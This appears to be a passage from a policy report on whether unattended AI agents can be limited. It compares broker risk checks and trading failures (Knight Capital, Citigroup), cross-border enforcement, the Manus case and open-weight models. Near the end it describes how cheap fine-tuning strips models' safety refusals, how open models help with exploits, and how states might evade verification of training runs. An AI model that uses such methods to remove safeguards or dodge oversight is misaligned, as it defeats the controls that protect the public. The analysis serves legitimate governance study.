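E-mini futures began to recover after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. The investor's program continued to sell until 2:51. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes regulators' staff as concluding that such pauses give people time to reassess and programs time to reset. Nobody can reassess much in five seconds, so most of the benefit probably came from programs resetting.

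CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and the company said its automatic controls had worked as designed. CME had a reputation to protect, but Chilton also thought there was no single culprit. A pause at the exchange works whatever the cause, but if they are right, inspecting the investor's program beforehand might not have revealed the danger, because it depended on what everyone else's programs were doing.

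American regulators therefore extended automatic pauses to individual shares. Under the version introduced from 2013, a share must trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If it reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

### One order through a broker's checks

Programs reach a stock exchange through a broker, a firm licensed to trade there. Before 2011 some brokers let clients use the broker's own identifier to send orders directly to an exchange, with no checks on the way. This "unfiltered" access accounted for an estimated 38% of American share trading, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates that trading. It calculated what a faulty program could do if it sent 1,000 orders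 a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes:

120,000 orders × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 ended unfiltered access by making brokers check every order before it reaches the exchange. Suppose a two-person trading firm has a credit limit of $1 million with its broker, and its program sends one of these $6,000 orders. The broker's computers check the following, usually in a fraction of a second:

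1. **Access.** The order must come from a person and account that the broker has approved.
2. **Permission.** The client must be allowed to trade this share and must have met any legal condition that applies before the order.
3. **Price and size.** An order at $200 instead of $20, or for 300,000 shares instead of 300, would fail.
4. **Repetition.** An order that appears to duplicate others would fail.
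5. **Credit.** The $6,000 must not take the client above its $1 million limit, or the broker above its own limit for all trading.

The order passes, the exchange executes it, and the broker's surveillance staff immediately receive a report. Then the program develops the fault the SEC imagined. Even if the repetition check missed it, the first 166 orders would use $996,000 of the limit and the broker would refuse the next one. The firm's exposure would stop growing after about a sixth of a second, without either owner having to act.

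Unlike OpenClaw's owner, who can change its approval setting at any time, the trading firm cannot change the broker's limits. The rule puts those limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", although a client that is also a registered broker can take over some of the regulatory checks. The guide *SEC's Rule 15c3-5* explains that the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The broker is also legally responsible for all trading under its identifier.

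The rule treats orders typed by hand and orders generated by a program the same way, so the broker never has to find out which kind it has received or whether anyone is supervising.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

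In late July a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges and missed the eighth. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded until the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer had a way to stop. The new code used the same internal signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

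When the market opened on 1 August, the signal reached the eighth server and Power Peg began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and lost over $460 million.

People were overseeing this system. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because they were not designed as alerts. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw the unwanted shares accumulating. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

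The shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The account's total holdings grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately. Qualified people who were present and trying to help took 45 minutes to stop them.

Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper Knight had earlier commissioned from academics, supported the SEC's proposal because poorly funded brokers were giving electronic traders access with weak controls.

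### What European firms must do

The European Union regulates the trading firm more closely. Its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as timing, price or quantity "with limited or no human intervention". Article 17 and the more detailed Regulation 2017/589 set duties for each stage of a program's use:

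- **Before release**, the firm must test the program, including its connection to the exchange, and introduce it under tight limits.
- **Before each order**, automatic controls must check price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- **During trading**, the trader in charge and a separate risk team must monitor the program in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
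- **In an emergency**, the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange at once, through what the regulation calls "kill functionality".

The firm must also tell its regulator that it uses algorithms, and exchanges require members to mark which orders an algorithm produced. Germany had already introduced licensing for high-frequency traders in 2013.

These European rules allow full autonomy in the sense used here, because nobody has to approve an order before the program sends it, but they require firms to have someone watching the program while it runs. Regulators can enforce this duty because the firms are licensed, keep records and expect inspections. An inspector can ask who was on duty at 10:14 and which alerts that person received. A hobbyist running OpenClaw does not have such records and is not subject to inspection.

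### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and they applied when a Citigroup trader in London made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the order. A pop-up window also listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed it. A trading program began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces. It had sold $1.4 billion across Europe when the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Swedish shares briefly fell by as much as 8%. The bank lost about $48 million, and in 2024 British regulators fined it £61.6 million.

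Automatic refusal stopped 57% of the mistaken order, while the warnings, which relied on a person's judgement, stopped none of it. A law that required only human approval would have allowed the sale, because a human had approved it.

### How well the limits have worked

Other cases show that a firm can set its limits too high to be useful. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 after its controls failed to prevent a series of market disruptions. It had allowed single orders of 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares on an average day. Goldman Sachs paid $7 million over an August 2013 incident in which faulty software sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders.

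Penalties of this size are small for large banks, and Knight's was less than 3% of what it had already lost. The losses are a better deterrent, because the firm whose program fails usually bears them first. The cases were also comparatively easy to prove, because the SEC had to establish what the limits were and whether they could stop an order, which is simpler than proving whether somebody was attentive.

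It is hard to measure how much safer the limits made the market, because regulators introduced the broker's checks and the automatic pauses within a few years of each other. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, while some types may worsen periods of stress. This finding does not show how well the rules worked. The pauses also caused problems on 24 August 2015, when they stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and made it harder to work out what some of those funds were worth.

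### The plan to inspect source code

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which went beyond limits on orders. It would have required certain trading firms to register even if they held no customers' money. They would have had to keep their source code and show it to the regulator without a subpoena. They would also have had to record who made each important change, when and why, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*.

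The industry objected to almost every part. The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the first version, then 19 more after a public meeting, all of which expressed concern. A softer version in 2016 did not settle the dispute, and the commissioners withdrew the plan in 2020 by three votes to two. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) includes their reasons:

- The chairman, Heath Tarbert, rejected the assumption that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought a fixed list of controls would have frozen the technology of 2015 into law, and that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator.
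- Brian Quintenz considered the access to source code "likely unconstitutional".
- Rostin Behnam, who dissented, pointed to autumn 2019, when the volume of data from trading in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold. He argued that mandatory limits on messages could have prevented it.
- Dan Berkovitz also dissented. He conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but wanted to keep its efforts to identify and control risks.

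The replacement consists of three short principles. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions, apply automatic controls to all electronic orders, and report significant disruptions to the CFTC. Behnam complained that the principles required little that exchanges were not already doing.

The withdrawal suggests that it would be hard to regulate agents by inspecting their scaffolds. The CFTC could not get routine access to trading programs even from professional firms in a heavily regulated industry. Source code might not have helped much anyway, since Knight's code had been on its own servers for years and nobody there noticed the fault.

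### Why a market is easier to control

| Feature | Share and futures markets | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect | Licensed firms and their approved clients. About 1,100 brokers belonged to an American stock exchange at the end of 2008 | Almost anyone with a computer |
| Where they can act | A few dozen exchanges and similar venues | Millions of websites, inboxes and databases |
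| Identity | Each order carries a broker's identifier | Most requests carry no proof of who sent them |
| Form of an action | A standard message with a product, price and quantity | Any mixture of text, code and clicks |
| Size of a possible loss | Mostly price times quantity, which a computer can check before the order | Often unknown until afterwards |
| Who pays first for a mistake | Usually the firm whose program failed | Often a stranger |

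The most important difference may be that an agent can do serious damage with one small, ordinary action. A broker can stop a runaway trading program without understanding its strategy, because an order that could do serious damage is usually large or one of many. But if the repair firm's agent emails a customer's bank details to the wrong person, no limit on the size or number of messages would catch it.

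Law and industry agreements created some of the market's advantages. Unfiltered access was common until the SEC prohibited it, and exchanges require orders to carry identifiers. A legislature could try to create similar conditions for agents by requiring licensed gateways and credentials. But only people who want to trade have to deal with an exchange, while nearly everyone uses the internet, so the cost and the loss of privacy would be far greater.

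### Limits that other gatekeepers could copy

Banking is the closest match, because payments have amounts, payees and identified senders. Suppose the repair firm's bank refuses identical payments within an hour and caps the firm's overnight total at £2,000. If the agent gets stuck and keeps paying the same £840 invoice, the first check stops the second payment. If the amounts differ by a penny, the first check allows them, but the cap stops the third payment. The bank doesn't need to know whether an agent or the bookkeeper sent the payments. Many banks already have daily limits, but customers can often raise them. A single £840 payment to a fraudster would also pass both checks.

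The broker's legal responsibility would be harder to copy. A broker chooses its clients and can demand money from them in advance. A bank that was legally responsible for everything its customers' agents paid for would probably refuse to deal with agents or charge heavily for them.

Cloud companies can limit spending and the number of requests, and can stop every server in an account at once. These controls contain a runaway bill but not much else, because other damage can happen too fast for them. PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds. A compulsory delay before anyone can erase backups would give people time to notice, as the exchanges' pauses do.

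App platforms can also limit volume. A free Gmail account can send about 500 messages a day, so an agent would need 20 days to send 10,000 fraudulent emails from one account. The agent's owner could avoid this limit by opening more accounts or running a private mail server. By contrast, a trading firm that wants to avoid its broker's limits has to persuade another licensed broker to accept it.

All these limits work only if the agent passes through a gatekeeper. An agent that works on its owner's files never reaches one, and an agent that breaks into a company's computers bypasses the company's controls.

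### Trading bots without a broker

On decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges, trading itself has no gatekeeper. Uniswap, the best known, is a set of programs on Ethereum, a shared record of transactions kept by thousands of computers. A trading bot can use Uniswap at any hour without opening an account or giving a name.

The bot signs an order with the secret key to its wallet. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the record of transactions, adds the order to that record. Uniswap's program makes the exchange if the wallet holds enough coins and the price is no worse than the limit in the order. Nothing in this process checks for repeated orders or enforces a credit limit set by somebody else, and nobody can reverse the trade. The company behind Uniswap can block users from its website, but bots can trade without using it.

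In September 2022 one of these bots made about $1 million by exploiting another trader's mistake. Roughly an hour later, an attacker used a flaw in the bot's code to take about $1.4 million from it. No broker could refuse the transfer, and no exchange could cancel it. The only limit on the loss was the amount of money the bot could access. The owner of any agent can set a similar limit by giving the agent a prepaid balance instead of access to a bank account, but this protects the owner, not the people the agent deals with.

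The validators come closest to being a chokepoint, and some have tried to act as one. After the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, many validators began using services that left out transactions involving it. By November, those services supplied more than three-quarters of new entries in Ethereum's record on some days. Tornado Cash transactions took longer but still went through, because each needed only one validator willing to include it.

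## Can one country's limit hold when agents run across borders?

A government can make a company obey a limit on unattended agents if the company sells to its residents or owns property on its territory. It has much less power over an agent whose owner lives abroad, even if the agent regularly deals with the country's citizens. An agent's parts can also be in several countries, so the authority whose rule the owner broke may be unable to enforce it against her.

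### One agent in four countries

Suppose a self-employed recruiter in Leeds uses an agent to rank job applicants for a hotel in Dublin. The agent's scaffold runs on a rented server in Singapore and calls a closed model on its developer's servers in the United States. Overnight, the agent reads 200 applications with nobody watching, and in the morning the hotel receives ten names to interview. Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so from December 2027 a trained person will have to oversee an agent like this. A rejected applicant suspects that nobody oversaw it and complains to the Irish regulator.

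| Part of the agent | Country | Within reach of the local authorities | Use to the Irish regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants and client | Ireland | The hotel, its staff and its records | It can question the hotel and press it to drop the recruiter |
| Owner | Britain | The recruiter, her laptop and her bank account | Little, unless she has also broken a British law |
| Scaffold | Singapore | The company that rents out the server | Account records, if Singaporean law lets officials obtain them |
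| Model and developer | United States | The developer and its servers | The agent's requests, which would not show whether she was awake |

The Irish regulator enforces the rule, but the recruiter is under British jurisdiction. English courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so an Irish penalty would affect her mainly if she had money in Ireland or wanted to keep working there. Closing the Singapore server would achieve little, because she could move the scaffold to her laptop. The regulator's best target is the hotel, her client in Dublin. If the agent had instead sent unwanted messages to strangers there, the regulator would have had nobody to question.

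Her position would be much worse if the agent had broken into the hotel's computers on her instructions. Hacking is a crime in both Britain and Ireland, and about 80 states have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty under which police forces help one another collect evidence of cybercrime. Extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both places, so leaving an agent unsupervised would normally qualify only if both countries had outlawed it.

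### Where the AI Act applies and where Europe can enforce it

The recruiter in Leeds falls under the EU AI Act because the hotel uses her list in the Union. The Act's *Article 2* covers deployers in the Union and any provider, wherever it is based, that puts a system on the Union's market. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the Union. *Recital 22* gives a similar example, in which a European company contracts work out to a firm abroad that runs a high-risk system and sends back the results.

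The category could include almost anyone if read literally. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing from a London law firm, gives the example of a single AI-generated item made in India or the United States and shared on social media in Europe. Under Commission guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use should not by itself trigger the duties. The law firm finds it unclear how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised, since a line in the terms of use may not be enough.

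A law can cover conduct abroad without giving anyone the power to enforce it there. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, wrote in August 2026 that states may legislate about conduct elsewhere, but that a state that enforces its laws in Singapore without consent breaches Singapore's sovereignty (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach*). The AI Act partly gets around this problem for companies that want European customers. It requires some foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union, who has legal duties and whom regulators can question.

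A country's limit is hard to enforce against a company with no office there. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a face-recognition database from photographs it collected online, including pictures of Europeans. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities fined it more than €90 million in total under the General Data Protection Regulation. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In 2023, the French authority found that the company had not complied with its first decision and imposed a further €5.2 million penalty. If regulators struggle to collect from a known company with a published address, they have little hope of collecting from a hobbyist on another continent.

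### Export controls and mutual recognition

An export control limits what a country's own companies may supply to foreigners. The government has authority over those companies, so it can act alone and quickly, as the United States did in June 2026 with its order against Anthropic's models. But once the product is abroad, the government needs help from other countries. In its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, the same Singaporean ministry said it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though its customs officers help foreign investigators where local law permits.

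Even that help depends on somebody asking for it. In March 2026, American prosecutors brought an indictment over AI technology that they said had reached China illegally. Three weeks later, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that the United States had not approached it to share information about any Singaporean involvement (*Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

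Export controls also govern who receives a product rather than how they use it. An American licence could require foreign customers to supervise their agents, but someone would have to check that a customer in Leeds, for example, was doing so.

Mutual recognition could supply that person. Two regulators agree to accept each other's inspections, as the American and European medicines regulators do for drug factories. A British inspector could then visit the recruiter, and the Irish regulator would rely on the result. This suits banks and large recruitment firms, which regulators already inspect. But both countries need comparable rules, and the major powers do not yet regulate the same thing. The EU's duties depend on what an agent is for, while China's 2026 policy sorts decisions by whether the user or the agent may take them.

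### Weak encryption for foreigners

In the early 1990s the American government classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. From 1992 they could easily get permission for programs with secret keys of up to 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many, roughly 3 followed by 26 zeros.

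In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the key to a message protected by the export version. It took eight days and about 120 ordinary workstations, with some help from larger machines.

The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption. Until the government relaxed them in January 2000, most people outside North America used browsers with weak keys, and some American companies sold the weak version at home too, to avoid maintaining two. In 2015 researchers found that about a quarter of secure web servers still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make some modern browsers use them.

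People who wanted strong encryption got it despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters carried a later version's source code to Europe on paper and scanned more than 6,000 pages in Norway. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong.

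That foreign supply was a main reason for the change in 2000, because American companies were losing sales to competitors the rule did not apply to. Online shopping also needed secure payments, and courts had begun to treat source code as speech.

A national limit on agents would probably have similar results. It could change what large companies sell but would do little about enthusiasts. They have an easier task than PGP's supporters had, because strong encryption takes expertise to write, while an agent scaffold can be a hundred lines of Python.

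### Manus and the order from Beijing

Manus is an agent that plans and carries out long tasks, and its makers promised that it would be "truly autonomous". Its parent company tried to change countries, and for some months it appeared to have succeeded. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, sets out most of the chronology:

- **April 2022.** The Beijing company whose engineers would develop the early version comes into being.
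- **August 2023.** A sister company registers in Singapore, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025).
- **March 2025.** Manus opens to invited users.
- **April–May 2025.** Benchmark, a Californian investment firm, leads a $75 million funding round, which the US Treasury then reviews.
- **Mid-2025.** The headquarters moves to Singapore. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, reports that 40 of the 120 staff moved and the rest lost their jobs.
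- **29 December 2025.** Manus announces that it is joining Meta. Press estimates of the price range from $2 billion to $3 billion.
- **27 April 2026.** China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibits the purchase and orders the parties to undo it.
- **1 September 2026.** Manus becomes independent again under its founders.

Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the order was one line long and gave no reasons. The law allows no appeal against it. On paper an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but Chambers reconstructs how Chinese law could apply. The statute on foreign investment covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly", and the commission's order concerned the "Manus project", not the shares of a particular company. If the project began in Beijing and its engineers and technology came from there,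 whoever bought the Singaporean company was investing indirectly in a Chinese business. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), also a lawyer's analysis, reaches much the same conclusion, that regulators look at the substance of a business rather than where its holding company is registered.

Chinese officials had people and money within reach in China, so they did not have to enforce anything in Singapore. In early 2025 the founder Xiao Hong still held 28% of the Beijing company. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that China had barred two founders from leaving. Chambers cites a *Wall Street Journal* account in which officials had only advised two executives to stay. Meta's websites are blocked in China, but Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers based there, mostly advertisers trying to reach foreigners. Outsiders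 cannot tell which of these mattered most.

Undoing the deal took months. By June, Meta had separated its data systems from Manus and told staff to wind down their use of Manus, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. In August, Manus deleted data that some users had created since the purchase, after giving them a day to back it up, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent, reportedly paid Meta $2 billion for the company (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026).

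The case is good evidence that a company with founders, investors and a history in one country cannot escape that country's jurisdiction by moving its headquarters. It is much weaker evidence that a country can limit agents running across borders. The order changed who owned Manus but not how it ran. The agent kept serving users from Singapore, and in the September announcement the company promised that it would act for them more proactively. A government also could not use such an order against a person who rents a server in Singapore, because there would be no $2 billion sale to block.

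### Do national limits only move agents elsewhere?

If one country banned unattended agents, their owners might move them abroad, since switching to a foreign host or model is easy. The country could then lose the businesses that sell these agents while its residents still received messages from agents abroad. Americans similarly kept betting on offshore websites after Congress acted against online gambling, and South Koreans moved to foreign sites when domestic sites began checking identities.

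Defenders of national rules answer that companies will follow a large market's rules to keep its customers, and sometimes apply them everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The effect depends partly on the market's size and the regulator's ability to enforce its rules, and the EU has both. It also depends on what Bradford calls non-divisibility, which means that making separate versions costs more than selling one strict version worldwide.

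AI models often meet that condition. Slaughter and May point out that running a different model for each region can take a prohibitive amount of computing. They say Anthropic has already made a worldwide change to comply with the AI Act's requirement that providers mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. Anthropic's method slightly alters the model's choice of words, and customers far from Europe complained about it.

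An approval step is different because varying it between countries takes almost no work. OpenClaw already offers five settings, so a commercial vendor could ship `ask` to customers in Dublin and `full` to customers in Dallas. The Brussels effect therefore gives good reason to expect European rules on *models* to spread, but only weak reason to expect this of a European rule on supervision. Large multinational customers might still prefer one setting for all their offices, which would extend the rule's effect somewhat beyond Europe.

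There is little evidence so far that rules on agents have made anyone relocate. The most obvious candidate, Manus, left China for Singapore almost a year before China published its policy on agents in May 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026) attributes the move to American limits on investing in Chinese AI and to the company's wish to use American models such as Claude. Gordon adds that a Singaporean company could more easily buy advanced chips. There is clearer evidence that companies withhold products in response to rules. In 2024, for example, Apple delayed its AI features in Europe and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

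This lack of evidence is weak support for either answer. Europe's supervision duties have not started, and no country has yet banned unattended agents outright, so companies have had no such rules to avoid by moving. The Manus order may also have affected their decisions about moving. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Chinese-founded start-ups dropped plans to move abroad, while Gordon expects some founders to set up overseas from the start.

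### What inspectors would have to verify

If enough countries adopted the same limit, relocation would matter less, but each country would want to know that the others were complying. Researchers have worked out in some detail how governments might verify an agreement on large training runs, and their methods show why a limit on unattended agents would be harder to verify.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors re-run randomly chosen parts of a computing job and compare the results with what its owner declared. Suppose a company divides its record of a training run into 1,000 stages and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors re-run each stage with a probability of 5%, the chance that they test at least one false stage is

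1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

They can also check whether the model improved at the rate expected from its training, since performance rises fairly regularly with computing power.

A state could still cheat by splitting a large training run between small data centres or disguising training as inference, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). One promising countermeasure would limit how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need very fast connections and inference can manage with slower ones. This limit is meant to allow inference, so it would not stop unattended agents from running.

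Inspectors can check training by re-running it because training is a computation. If they re-ran the Leeds recruiter's requests, they would get much the same ranking of applicants whether or not she had reviewed the list. They could confirm which model ranked the applicants, but not that a person had approved the ranking.

Undeclared activity is the larger problem. The 60,000 chips in the training run described earlier would draw 42 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is what well over 100,000 British homes use on average. Satellites and electricity companies can find a site like that, but they can't find a laptop running a scaffold.

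Inspectors abroad would also need the host government to give them access to staff, shift schedules and offices, and that government may be running unattended agents itself. An intelligence agency has obvious uses for agents that search foreign networks all night, and it can run them on its own computers.

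## What do open-weight models change for each kind of enforcement?

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline worldwide within hours because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic or its licensed hosts controlled. Nobody can do that to a model whose weights (parameters) are already on private computers around the world. A ban that relies on developers therefore can't stop people from running these models, and how much that weakens the ban depends on how good the models are and who can afford to run them.

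### Four to ten months behind

The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which published the weights in early November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model's score on that index as 55, and the best closed models were still 11 to 12 points ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

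Agent Arena ranks models on their work as agents for real users, based on whether users confirm that a task is done, whether they complain or correct the agent, and whether its commands fail. Over more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses hacking tests to measure, in months, the gap between open-weight and closed models. In one test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, it matched closed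 models released four months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added three harder networks with better defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, performed about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, though neither completed the hardest network. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, and the research group Epoch AI have made similar comparisons, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks.

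| Measured by | Date | Subject | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | After GLM-5.2's release in June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
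| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4 months, or 5 counting from the release of the weights |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones, perhaps because some of the public questions are in their training data. The private results are therefore probably more reliable, and the true lag may be nearer the top of the range.

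It also varies greatly with the task. In July a joint British and American test gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 32.2% on hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) put the model almost level with the leader on office work that involves thousands of files. Kimi K3 scored 1543 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1574, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, the better model would win

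1 / (1 + 10^((1543 − 1574)/400)) ≈ 54%

of direct comparisons, which is little better than a coin toss. Kimi K3 also solved nearly all the programming problems in the earlier comparison of scaffolds, even in the simplest one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that it and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business. A deployer who could use only open-weight models would give up a good deal in hacking and very little in bookkeeping.

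### From a laptop to twenty-four chips

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits each. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, with some loss of quality. The table shows three smaller open-weight models with the same compression. Its prices are round figures for the machine alone, assuming an H100 chip costs $25,000 to buy or $2.50 an hour to rent.

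| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | A machine that could run it | Cost to buy | Cost to rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B (OpenBMB) | 15 billion | 7.5 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory | $1,000 | Not needed |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | A home computer with a 24 GB graphics card | $3,000 | Not needed |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 60 GB | One H100 | $25,000 | $1,800 |
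| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight H100s each | $600,000 | $43,200 |

Few people will run the largest models themselves, because using a hosted model is much cheaper. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens, so the heavy user in the earlier estimate, whose agent read 144 million tokens a month, would pay about $288 a month. Renting the chips would cost 150 times as much. Hosted open-weight models can also be much cheaper than closed ones. A 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

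People can also run a large model privately on a server with ordinary memory, but more slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, which take up 52 gigabytes after compression. A server with 1.5 terabytes of memory, read at 500 gigabytes a second, could therefore generate at most about ten tokens a second. That would be frustratingly slow for someone waiting for a reply, but it may be fast enough for an agent working overnight.

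Models that fit on a home machine are weaker. In December, Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5-15B a score of 11, the highest of any open-weight model that uses fewer than 4 billion parameters at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, though the index may have changed slightly since. A good graphics card can run a much better model than MiniCPM5-15B. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card matched the best closed models of a year earlier or less. That finding is more than a year old, and the largest models have grown a great deal since.

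### Release cannot be undone

Anyone with a gigabit internet connection can download the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three hours, then copy it, share it and run it offline. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models come with "no undo button".

According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic could repair the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once. If somebody found a similar flaw in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. A licence that forbade unattended use would not help much. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

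Further training can also remove a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. In 2025 AISI found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Users can even do this by accident while retraining a model for a harmless purpose. Sometimes a model has few refusals to remove. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits as an agent.

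Gomes points out that the 2024 experiment also worked on a closed model, because OpenAI let customers retrain it. But OpenAI can examine what customers submit for training and can stop offering the service, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't inspect or stop retraining that others do on their own computers.

### Can training remove the ability to act?

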